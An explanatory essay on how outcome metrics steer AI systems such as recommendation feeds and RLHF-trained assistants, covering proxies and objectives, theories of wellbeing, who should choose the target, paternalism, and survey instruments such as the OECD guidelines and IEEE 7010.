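# Choosing outcome metrics to align AI systems with human values

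## How a metric comes to steer an AI system

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. Most of these systems work by optimisation. Engineers choose a number to represent success, and the software adjusts its settings or actions to raise it. For example, a social media feed orders posts to attract the most clicks and replies, and a scheduling program arranges shifts to get the most out of staff hours. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, is optimisation by definition, because training a neural network means searching for the internal settings that lower a "cost function", a formula that scores its errors. A metric is any number used to judge or steer a system. The choice of metric strongly influences how a system affects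 people, and on one view, choosing it well is most of what alignment requires.

In *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Stray (2020) starts from the premise that virtually every AI algorithm maximises some metric, and that maximising the wrong one does harm. A feed that maximises engagement (user actions such as clicks, likes and comments) may learn to serve clickbait and outrage. Software that maximises efficiency may give workers erratic schedules, and software that maximises profit may charge poorer people more for the same product. Psychologists and governments have spent decades developing metrics that try to measure how people's lives are going. Stray, who was then at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose funders include Facebook and Google, wants AI companies to make such metrics a standard part of their work.

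Stray's argument is much more careful than his title. He argues that large-scale optimisation is already happening, so a company that declines to measure the effects on people leaves the existing target in place. He does not quite claim that AI should maximise wellbeing. He also does not claim that a good metric is enough, and he expects a system that optimises only for survey answers to fail in predictable ways. His argument is harder to refute than the title because showing that wellbeing surveys are flawed does not show that click counts are any better.

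Stray also limits the claim to what he calls "narrow alignment", which means aligning existing systems that do one job rather than a future machine with general intelligence. He thinks the narrow problem is much easier because engineers can watch how a working system behaves and change its goal when it goes wrong. He wrote in April 2020, before general-purpose assistants were widely used. An assistant that helps people with both tax forms and divorces does not have one job, so it is less obvious which metric its makers should watch.

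### Outcome, measure, proxy and objective

"Metric" can mean several things, which an example helps to distinguish. In this example, the owners of an app where people follow their friends want its users to be less lonely.

The *outcome* is what happens in people's lives, in this case whether users are less lonely after some months with the app. A *measure* is an instrument that records the outcome, here a short loneliness questionnaire that the company sends to a random sample of users every three months. The ranking software cannot use the questionnaire directly, because it has to order a few hundred posts when someone opens the app, and nobody has filled in a questionnaire about a feed that does not exist yet. So the engineers need a *proxy*, a quantity that the software can compute for each post and that stands in for the questionnaire. If they have read that people who talk with friends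 online feel less lonely, they might choose the probability that the user will reply to a friend's post. The *objective* is the whole formula that the software maximises. It will contain the proxy and almost certainly other quantities, such as the probability of a like, each with its own weight.

Each of these links can fail even if the others hold. Lonely people may not admit their loneliness on a questionnaire. Replies to friends may be mostly arguments. Or the proxy may be good but have so little weight in the objective that likes still determine the order of the feed.

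Thomas and Uminsky describe a case, from work by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, in which the problem was already in the data and easy to miss. The researchers looked for the factors in medical records that best predict a future stroke. The strongest included accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records contained billing codes for strokes rather than the strokes themselves, and a patient gets a billing code by having access to a doctor, going to see one and getting the right tests. The model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

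Some papers don't distinguish the proxy from the objective. For example, *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* treats the single number that an objective function produces as the proxy for an abstract goal. The distinction is useful because most objectives combine several proxies, and somebody has to decide how to combine them.

### Ranking by prediction, training on preferences

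The mixture is easiest to see in a feed. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual design from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Software first removes forbidden items, then narrows the remainder to 500 or so candidates, gives each candidate a score, and reshuffles the top of the list for variety. To produce the score, models that have learned from past behaviour estimate how likely this user is to react to this post in various ways. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

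score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Real formulas also contain terms that are not about engagement, such as a penalty for probable junk news. Platforms rank by engagement because it keeps people on the site. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months.

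X (formerly Twitter) published the code of its main feed in August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that the release included the parameters that weight each signal. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk through that code, counts about sixty predictions for every post. At the time of publication, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. In an invented example, a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, while a stranger's joke has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives the photo 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 and the joke 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, so the photo ranks first. If the weight on replies were cut from 5 to 1, the joke would rank first, 0.16 to 0.14, with no change in the posts or the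 reader.

The weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, not counts of what users have already done. People therefore got it wrong when they claimed after the release that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The weights also compensate for how rare an action is, so they are not a direct measure of the company's values. Hardly anyone reports a post, so the predicted probability of a report is always tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report, the joke would lose 0.234, which is more than its whole score.

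The code also contains a proxy very similar to the imaginary app's. For original posts between people who follow each other, X raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20. A company might do that because it wants people to have closer friendships, or because people who talk to friends come back more often and see more advertisements. The formula would be the same either way, so we can't tell from the objective alone which outcome the company wanted.

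The number that steers an AI assistant comes from people's opinions of its answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer starts with a language model that can already write, has it produce two answers to the same request, and asks a person which is better. After collecting many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones people prefer tend to score higher. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. The developer then trains the assistant, by trial and error, to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as.

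In the terms above, people's choices between answers are the measure, and the reward model's score is a proxy that is also the main part of the objective. The outcome would be something like whether the person was better off for having asked, which nobody records in this procedure.

### Four ways to maximise the same number

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" could mean at least four things. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, distinguish these meanings by what the metric is used to decide.

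| Level | What the metric decides | Time span | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Whether a team or the whole company is succeeding | Ongoing | Daily users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdback objective | Whether a team's work paid off, in comparison with a random group that never received the new features | 6–12 months | Change in views, daily users or quality |
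| Launch objective | Whether to release a particular feature | 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function objective | Which post goes above which | Every time the feed loads | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

A metric can be harmless at one of these levels and damaging at another. Showing total clicks on a company dashboard does no harm. But if the ranking formula gives predicted clicks a large weight, the software will rank misleading headlines above honest ones that are less likely to be clicked.

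The length of time over which a metric is measured also matters. Facebook kept a random group of users on a formula with fewer "quality" terms, which demote clickbait and pages that exist to carry advertisements. After a month this group was more active by most metrics, with views up by around 0.4%, but after two years it was less active. A company that decided on launches after a few weeks of activity data would therefore remove the quality terms and give its users more clickbait, even though the same data collected over years would favor keeping them. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. A rule of launching only what raises watch time within two weeks would probably have blocked the change.

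These are only two cases, and both concern how much people used a product rather than how their lives went. Still, they show that there is no single answer to what a company optimises. The problem is worse for wellbeing than for watch time, because a company can adopt scores on a loneliness questionnaire as a goal, but those scores rarely move within a two-week test and cannot go into the ranking formula at all. A chief executive could truthfully say that the company's goal is its users' wellbeing even though the company decides every launch and every ranking by clicks.

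### Stray's five steps

Stray's procedure is in effect a way of connecting the top level to the bottom one. It runs as follows:

1. Select a wellbeing metric, perhaps from an existing framework. A typical one asks people: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Stray thinks that the people whom the system affects should have their greatest say at this point.
2. Define a proxy. The company must be able to collect data for it, it should cover only the people whom the system affects, and engineers must be able to estimate it for outputs that the system has not yet produced.
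3. Judge the team that builds and runs the system by that proxy.
4. Translate it into code, for example by changing the objective. This step is optional, since the team may find other ways to improve the number.
5. Keep re-evaluating the wellbeing metric, in case conditions change or it starts to cause side effects of its own.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because a metric can steer a system through the people who build it, without entering a formula. For example, a team whose performance review depends on a loneliness score might cut late-night notifications without changing the ranking. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020), a journal version of the argument, describes putting wellbeing metrics into the objectives of both algorithms and the teams that build them.

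Companies have usually started from a complaint rather than a chosen outcome. *What are you optimizing for?*, by Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, found a common pattern in how large platforms had modified their systems. Designers notice something bad, such as clickbait, and train a model to recognise it, typically from examples that people have labelled. They then use the model to adjust the system, which they may do in training, in launch decisions, or by moving items up and down as the feed loads. This process is much the same as Stray's steps 2 to 4. Stray and colleagues object that starting from complaints favours the problems that designers and their friends happen to notice, and that fixing one problem can cause another. For example, a switch from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Stray's main example of a company that started from wellbeing is Facebook,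 which rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018.

Whether any of this amounts to alignment depends partly on two questions that the five steps leave open. The first is whether metrics can capture human values at all. Stray describes choosing a metric as a search for the overlap between what is right and what people can measure, and Thomas and Uminsky hold that many of the things we care about lie outside that overlap. The second is what happens to a metric once a powerful system starts to optimize for it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target, so Stray expects any given metric to have a limited useful life.

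Stray recommends metrics partly as a tool of accountability, and he calls the lack of any public evaluation the biggest weakness of Facebook's change. Outsiders can use the code X released to follow how a set of predictions becomes a score, but someone would still have to ask the feed's readers whether they are any less lonely.

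## Deciding what the metric should stand for and who decides

The owners of the imaginary app in the last section wanted their users to be less lonely. They could just as well have wanted them to laugh more, or to find what they came for and leave. Stray's procedure starts with choosing a wellbeing metric, but that choice depends on first deciding what counts as a good result, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on all the facts about a user.

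In an invented case, a bus driver named Nina opens a video app at 11 p.m. and searches for how to mend a puncture. After the five-minute clip, the app automatically plays a comedy sketch, and she keeps watching until 2 a.m. She laughs a lot until about midnight and hardly at all after that. Her shift starts at six, and she feels groggy all day. On Sunday she looks through a summary of her month's viewing and says she would rather have gone to bed after the puncture clip. She rates her life 8 out of 10, as she did before she installed the app. She is now too tired for the evening class she used to attend, though she says she doesn't miss it.

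| What the metric stands for | What to look at | Verdict on the night |
|---|---|---|
| What she chooses | Three hours of watching | A success until 2 a.m. |
| What she wants on reflection | Her answer on Sunday | A failure from 11.05 p.m. |
| How she feels | Her mood that night and the next day | Good until midnight, bad afterwards |
| How satisfied she is with her life | Her 8 out of 10 | No difference |
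| What she is able to do and be | Whether she could easily have stopped, and whether she can still take the class | A loss if she could not, even if she enjoyed it |

More data about Nina would not tell us which row to use.

### Six things a system could align with

The table leaves out the simplest answer, which is that the app should do what Nina tells it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six possible targets of alignment, beginning with *instructions*. Following them to the letter can be disastrous, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. A system could instead follow a person's *intentions*, meaning what she wants the instructions to achieve. The app had met both standards by 11.05 p.m., but neither covers the next three hours, when Nina gave no instructions and had no plan. Intentions can also be foolish or cruel, so Gabriel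 thinks there may be reasons to limit their role even when a system follows them well.

*Revealed preferences* are the preferences that a person's behaviour shows, and a feed ranked by engagement comes closest to serving these. But many different sets of preferences would produce the same behaviour. Nina's three hours could come from a love of comedy or from dread of the morning shift. People also sometimes want things that harm them or others, and a system that simply counts preferences will count those too. *Informed preferences* are what Nina would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Using these as the target removes some mistakes, but engineers then have to decide how to correct the preferences her behaviour shows. A rational, well-informed person can also still want to hurt someone.

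Gabriel looks more favorably on *interests*, or what is objectively best for a person. He thinks people disagree less about this than philosophers' arguments suggest, since most accept that health, security, education, autonomy and relationships are part of a good life. But he objects that an act can serve someone's interests and still be wrong. Stealing may benefit the thief, and a society might calm a riot by punishing an innocent person. He therefore favors *values*, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Moral principles can combine the other targets, for example by letting people direct a system as they wish unless this would harm someone else, but somebody has to choose the principles.

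A wellbeing metric is an attempt to measure interests, the fifth of Gabriel's alignment targets. If he is right, even a perfect wellbeing metric would cover only part of alignment, because a feed could improve its users' lives and still be unjust to other people.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort accounts of what makes a life go well into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes. *Hedonists* hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. For Jeremy Bentham, the value of a pleasure depended on how long and intense it was, so we would judge Nina's night by adding up the laughter and subtracting the grogginess.

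The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing you were in it. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write the novel and not just feel as if they had. Similarly, a company that designed its feed to maximise users' mood would have no reason to prefer an evening with friends to a convincing imitation of one. Hedonists can answer that our attachment to real achievement is a useful habit, since people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it. The encyclopedia entry warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the thought experiment, and the question remains open.

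According to *desire theories*, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Economists came to favour this view largely because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas choices are easy to observe. Derek Parfit responded by imagining a drug that is free and always available. The drug gives no pleasure, but once you start taking it, you want it badly every morning and suffer if you go without. If wellbeing were just the number and strength of satisfied desires, you would have a good reason to start taking it.

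Parfit's drug fairly describes what people fear from an engagement-ranked feed, and it gives the best reason not to treat choices as the standard for AI systems. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn people's emotional states, personalise persuasion or make it hard to leave. Such a system helps produce the preferences it then observes, and satisfying a preference that the system induced is not the same as helping a person flourish. An engineer who sees Nina come back every night can't tell from the log whether the app is meeting a need she already had or one it created.

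Desire theorists can respond by giving priority to what people want for their lives as a whole. Nina's wish to be a person who sleeps properly would then outrank her wish for one more sketch. But people can only want what they know about. The encyclopedia describes an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what life outside it is like. Counting only the desires people would have with full information solves this problem, but it doesn't resolve John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and most wants to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be best for her. Designers need not worry much about this last case, because few users resemble the mathematician. A great many do have conflicts like Nina's, between what they want now and what they want for their lives.

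Life satisfaction, which government surveys usually ask about, does not fit neatly into this scheme. The encyclopedia suggests that many psychologists who measure contentment are in effect assuming some kind of hedonism. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues instead that these psychologists hold a desire theory about life as a whole. This reading seems to fit Nina better, because her 8 is a judgement about her life, and she can give it on a day when she feels awful.

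A different objection applies both to her 8 and to desires. People get used to hardship and stop wanting what they don't expect to get. The economist Amartya Sen called preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences*, and pointed out that someone who is hungry and ill may still report being happy if she has learned to hope for little. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns on LibreTexts, gives Serene Khader's stricter definition. An adaptive preference is one that conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions bad for her flourishing, and that we think she would not have formed in better ones. Nina's indifference to her evening class might meet this definition.

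Choosing comedy over a dull class might also be a sensible preference. Khader warns that outsiders easily mistake a reasonable trade-off, or a lack of options, for distorted judgment. The evidence that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances is also mixed. Tania Burchardt found in a large British cohort study that past disadvantage strongly influenced which sixteen-year-olds stayed in full-time education when they had the chance. David Clark, reviewing work on poor countries, found only limited support for the adaptation argument. Adaptation is a real problem, but it does not entitle a company to ignore what its users tell it.

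*Objective list theories* hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person and others are bad for her, whatever anyone's attitude towards them. On most lists, Nina's lost sleep would count against the app even if she never minded it. The standard objection is that these theories are elitist, because they imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. One reply is to put autonomy on the list. Another is to adopt a hybrid view, on which friendship or knowledge benefits a person only if she also enjoys it or wants it.

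Sen's alternative, the capability approach, resembles the list, though he refuses to draw up the list himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that it concerns what people are actually able to do and be. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally malnourished, but only the person fasting could have eaten. Similarly, if the app has an obvious off switch and Nina ignores it, she chose to stay up, but if its design makes stopping hard, she has lost some of her ability to choose, even on the nights she enjoys. This standard is better than judging by hours alone, but a metric built on it needs much more information, because a viewing log records what Nina did and does not show what else she could have done.

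The theories often agree in extreme cases. Someone who is desperately lonely feels bad, wants company and lacks something that nearly every list of goods includes. But the theories disagree about ordinary evenings like Nina's, which make up most of what a feed affects.

### When to ask, and whose lives count

The answer also depends on when someone asks. Nina would have said at 11.45 p.m. that she was having a good time. Stray and colleagues favour later, better-informed judgements, and note that many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect. They suggest showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and viewing, giving them time to think, and then asking how well it matched their goals. Some companies have used versions of this, called "the regret test".

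Later is not always wiser, though. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) expresses the idea of reflective endorsement as a formula:

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

Here τ is a person's entire interaction with the system, θ_T is her preferences at time T, and D is how far she endorses that interaction given those preferences. The result depends on T. Nina disapproves if T is Sunday, but if T is two years from now, the app may have changed her tastes so much that she is glad of every late night. The paper uses a single date for simplicity and mentions alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a period. That would at least stop a company from picking the date when its users are happiest with it, but the app could still shape every answer they give during the period.

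Measuring over a long period also changes how to count discomfort. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an athlete who is in pain during training but proud of the result. They want developers of AI assistants to look at delayed outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals. Some philosophers also think that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, even if the total wellbeing is the same. An average over the weeks would not distinguish the two.

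So far we have considered only Nina's life, but a system can also affect other people, such as the sixty who ride her bus in the morning. Stray and colleagues give the real example of navigation software that sends traffic through quiet neighbourhoods, whose residents may never have used it. People on the same platform can also have different interests. Spotify has to serve both listeners and musicians, and it has defined a playlist as "fair" if it includes artists at different levels of popularity. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) recommends identifying everyone with a stake, then the broad values each holds, then goals specific enough to measure. In its example, a music listener wants songs from varied genres, while the provider wants more people to listen to classical music. Making these goals explicit shows the conflict, but someone still has to decide how to resolve it.

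The simplest way to settle it is to add up everybody's wellbeing. Sen objects that a total ignores who gets what. A disabled person may need costly equipment to reach the same level of welfare as others, so a society that maximised the total would move resources away from disabled people and towards those whose welfare costs less to raise. On a feed, a pleasant minute for each of ten million viewers may also outweigh a serious injury to one of Nina's passengers. Anderson and colleagues would instead add constraints on harm to others. No amount of benefit elsewhere can justify breaking a constraint, so constraints fit better with Gabriel's point that people have rights. They also have to be narrow, because nearly everything a platform does carries some small risk to someone.

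### Who gets to choose

At present, companies mostly decide what the metric should stand for. Metzler and Garcia (2023) observe in *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* that platforms usually pick the most profitable metrics. Even well-meaning companies may consult people about the wrong thing. Stray points out that Facebook asked users which interactions they found meaningful and trained its software on the answers, but did not ask them whether meaningful interactions were the right goal.

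Sen thinks that the people concerned must decide what matters in their lives, through public reasoning and democratic procedures, and that philosophers can only offer suggestions. He does not expect full agreement and argues that it may not be necessary. For example, four groups might think that literacy should count for a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth as much as health. Even if they never agree on a weight, they would all prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. A panel of users could similarly reject some ranking formulas without agreeing on the best one.

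Elected bodies have a mandate that a user panel lacks, and they can represent bus passengers as well as app users. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a metric can look objective while removing political decisions from democratic processes, which is a reason to involve democratic institutions. But a government that decides what a news feed maximises would also influence what citizens read about it. It is probably safer for legislatures to set limits and require disclosure than to choose the target. Metzler and Garcia add that polarised debate may make it hard to agree on any metric.

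Stray wants users to have a say but admits that he can't see how a large platform could put such a choice to a billion people, or even how to word the question. Reaching people has since become less of an obstacle. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* quotes the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026 and that no government or broadcaster has had two-way contact with so many people. Wording the question is still hard, because few people have a view on how much weight a ranking algorithm should give a predicted reply. One proposal is to show people two posts that differ in, say, how informative they are, and ask which should rank higher. Engineers can then work out the weights from many answers.

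Stray and colleagues describe a similar, small-scale project at a volunteer food delivery service. Min Kyung Lee and others worked with drivers, donors, recipients and the non-profit's staff on an algorithm for matching donations with recipients. The participants had to decide how to trade off their own interests against one another's, and efficiency against equity. The researchers built a model of each person's preferences and used the models to cast votes on the participants' behalf. They combined the votes with a Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and higher places earn more points. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second earns 1 and last earns 0. The researchers reported that the new algorithm distributed donations better and that people thought it was fairer.

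This is encouraging because the participants chose the objective itself and the software then followed it. But the service could identify everyone involved, whereas a global platform would have to rely on a sample, and people outside the sample might not accept the result.

A larger project let people choose what to measure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Delft University of Technology asked a design team how it could support its students and staff. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) describes the resulting system, My Wellness Check. Students, staff and mental health professionals helped design its questionnaire, which combined factors from wellbeing theory with factors the community named. The team used it for two years, with a total sample of 20,311. In a controlled experiment with 1,719 people, the community's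 version predicted more than other wellbeing questionnaires, and people found it significantly better to use. The designers say this does not prove that the whole system worked. The experiment suggests that participation can produce a better measure, but it does not show whether anyone's life improved.

Participation can also fail because the company doesn't have to act on it. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs project paid outside teams to test ways for the public to shape AI. According to *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, OpenAI left the teams free and most enjoyed the work, but many felt that OpenAI was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) calls for stakeholders to have authority over objectives and evaluation, not only a chance to comment. Even with that authority, adaptive preferences would still affect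 how people vote. Robeyns warns that a group brought up to expect little may leave important things off its own list. The remedy she describes is long discussion with the people concerned, which is feasible for a township project but very hard for a platform.

### The charge of paternalism

Any target other than users' own choices is open to the objection that somebody else is deciding how they should live. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing, but they warn that developers could build in moral assumptions without admitting it, nudge users towards them and call this benevolence. Anderson and colleagues, who propose an opt-in wellbeing mode for assistants, compare a good adviser to a parent who refuses a child's demands for candy. This comparison lends some support to the objection, because most users are adults who did not ask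 a software company to act as their parent.

One reply is that believing something is good for a person does not give you permission to impose it on them. Someone can believe that Nina would be better off asleep and also that nobody has the right to send her to bed. This is correct, so measuring wellbeing is not paternalistic in itself. But the company has to decide what Nina's feed shows next, so it cannot just hold an opinion about what is good for her.

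The practical replies concern consent. Anderson and colleagues want users to choose the mode, to see what it aims at and why its conclusions differ from theirs, and to be able to override it or switch it off. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", where a person authorises a system to help her act on her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition". If Nina sets a midnight limit in the afternoon, an app that enforces it carries out her own decision. She should still be able to cancel it, although a limit she can cancel with one tap at 12.01 a.m. may not help her much.

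Anderson and colleagues concede that opt-in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen design still steer people. They want those choices audited too. An opt-in mode may also do too little, because the people who most regret how they spend their evenings may never find the setting, and the company can leave the default unchanged.

Stray's argument that "doing nothing is also a mistake" applies here too. A feed has to put posts in some order, and someone at the company decided to order them by engagement, just as someone decided to add autoplay. Engagement is therefore a choice rather than a neutral default, though this does not show that any particular wellbeing metric is better. Engagement also has an advantage, which is that it depends on what users do rather than on a company's theory of how they should live. The charge of paternalism is therefore strong against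 a wellbeing target that a company imposes in secret, but much weaker against one that users choose, understand and can drop. Even then, consent only covers people who use the system. Nina can choose a mode that stops the videos at midnight, but her passengers, who may be affected by how late she watches, have no say in that choice.

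## Choosing a measure of wellbeing

Nina rated her life 8 out of 10 although she felt groggy all day. If the company had asked about her energy instead of her life, the same night of videos would have counted against the app. Choosing a questionnaire therefore settles part of the argument about what wellbeing is, even if nobody at the company has thought about it. These are some common instruments:

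| Instrument | What it asks | What it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction question | One rating of life as a whole, from 0 to 10 | Long-run effects, comparison with national figures | Why the rating changed |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Agreement with five statements, each from 1 to 7 | The same judgement with less noise | Day-to-day feelings |
| PERMA Profiler | 23 ratings from 0 to 10, covering several parts of a good life | Seeing which part changed | How much each part matters |
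| Repeated reports of momentary feeling | How pleasant each episode of the day was | Effects of a particular activity | Whether the person thinks it was worthwhile |
| PHQ-8 and GAD-7 | How often symptoms of depression (8 questions) and anxiety (7) occurred in the past two weeks | Detecting harm to mental health | Differences among people who have no symptoms |

The life satisfaction question is the usual starting point. Stray calls it surprisingly powerful, because passing moods have little effect on how people judge their whole lives and because the answers seem to match the way people make major decisions. This stability is a drawback for testing software, since an app that spoils one evening a week may not affect the answer. Ed Diener and colleagues' Satisfaction With Life Scale, from 1985, measures the same judgement with five statements. Few apps could change anyone's response in a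 month to the statement "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing".

Julie Butler and Margaret Kern based the PERMA Profiler on the psychologist Martin Seligman's theory that people flourish through positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. "Engagement" here means absorption in an activity rather than clicks, though someone absorbed in watching online videos might score high on both. Scoring each element separately is useful, but a company still has to decide what to do if relationships improve and accomplishment falls.

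Reports of momentary feeling suit a hedonist best. Researchers can prompt people by phone several times a day or ask them to keep a diary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes such a diary in its guidelines for national statistical offices. In the version in its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), people rate each episode of their day from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). A diary would record Nina's laughter before midnight and her grogginess at work, but not her later opinion that she should have gone to bed. A cheaper method is to ask people how happy, worried, calm or sad they felt yesterday. A person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the OECD advises against this method in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

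The PHQ-8 and GAD-7 measure how often people have problems such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things". Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and clinicians commonly treat a total of 10 on either scale as a sign of at least moderate symptoms. Many healthy people already score close to zero, so these scales can show that an app harms them but have little room to show that it helps. The WHO-5, a five-question index from the World Health Organization, measures positive wellbeing. Nina would score low on one of its statements, "I woke up feeling fresh and rested".

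The imaginary app's owners want users to be less lonely, so they need a loneliness questionnaire rather than any of these general instruments, which mix loneliness with everything else in a user's life. A general question is still worth adding in case the app reduces loneliness but makes something else worse.

### The OECD guidelines and IEEE 7010

Stray thinks AI developers probably shouldn't invent their own wellbeing metrics, because good ones took a long time to develop. My Wellness Check, the Delft questionnaire that students and staff helped design, is a reason not to treat this as a strict rule. But most teams lack both the time and the expertise to do what the Delft team did. Two organisations offer these teams ready-made material.

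The OECD's guidelines are the better established. According to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), which replaces a 2013 edition, close to 90% of member countries collected life satisfaction data in national household surveys by 2023. The core questions take about a minute and cover life satisfaction, whether people feel that the things they do are worthwhile, and how much pain they have felt over the past week. The pain question replaced three about yesterday's feelings. The OECD (2025) still considers those three valid, but says many surveys are too small for them. This change makes sense for a health ministry, but a video app has more reason to ask about feelings than about pain, and usually has enough users to do so.

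The life satisfaction question should come near the start of a survey, because a preceding question about income or politics can influence the answer. Analysts should report the share of people who answer 4 or below as well as the average, which can hide a very unhappy minority. People give higher ratings by phone than in person, and some studies find lower ratings online. A company therefore can't conclude that its users are unhappy by comparing the average from a pop-up survey in its app with a national average from interviews.

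The other document is specifically about AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published it on 1 May 2020. *IEEE 7010* (Musikanski and Havens, 2020) describes it as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI. The standard gives teams a set of wellbeing indicators and a procedure called the Well-Being Impact Assessment. Teams use the procedure to identify the people a system affects, including those it was never meant for, and to track what happens to them.

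IEEE 7010 is a "recommended practice", so companies don't have to follow it. The IEEE (2020) lists it as active and offers it for free, but the working group behind it has no current projects. IEEE retires standards that go ten years without revision, so this one will be retired in about 2030 unless it is revised. A successor group, the IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, proposes guides, workshops and possibly further standards.

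The standard's weakness is its breadth. Its definition of wellbeing, which the Happiness Alliance quotes, includes physical, mental and social flourishing, economic needs and a thriving natural environment. The standard is a useful checklist of effects that a team might overlook, but a company that can pick from so many indicators can probably find one that makes its product look good.

### How researchers validate a measure

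Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Nobody can observe a person's wellbeing directly and compare it with their questionnaire score, so researchers test construct validity indirectly.

Researchers first check whether a measure is reliable. People whose lives have not changed should give similar answers a few weeks apart, and people who score high on one question in a longer scale should tend to score high on the others. An unreliable measure makes research more expensive. If 30% of the variation in scores is noise, a study needs about 43% more people (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43) to detect the same real change.

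Researchers also check whether a measure agrees with related ones. Distressed people should be less satisfied with their lives, for example, so scores for distress and life satisfaction should be negatively correlated. Even clearly correlated measures may not be interchangeable. A hypothetical correlation of −0.45 would mean that the two measures shared only about 20% of their variation (the correlation squared). Arie Kapteyn and colleagues gave several sets of wellbeing questions to a panel of about 5,500 Americans. *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015) reports that the life evaluation questions all appeared to measure one thing, while positive and negative feelings formed separate groups. Life evaluation rose strongly with income, but feelings had no consistent relation to it.

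Survey questions or other indicators can be consistent with one another and still fail to measure what they are meant to. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) compared an index from online data with the World Values Survey across 30 countries. Each set of indicators was coherent, but the two agreed only modestly on which countries were doing well. This may be partly because the online index included depression and anxiety, for which the survey had no comparable questions. A company could have labelled either measure "wellbeing" on its dashboard.

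Researchers also test whether survey answers predict what people do later. The OECD notes that people who are dissatisfied with their job are more likely to quit, and people who are dissatisfied with their marriage are more likely to divorce. This is the most convincing kind of evidence because it compares answers with behavior rather than with other questionnaires. It shows that the answers reflect something people care enough about to act on.

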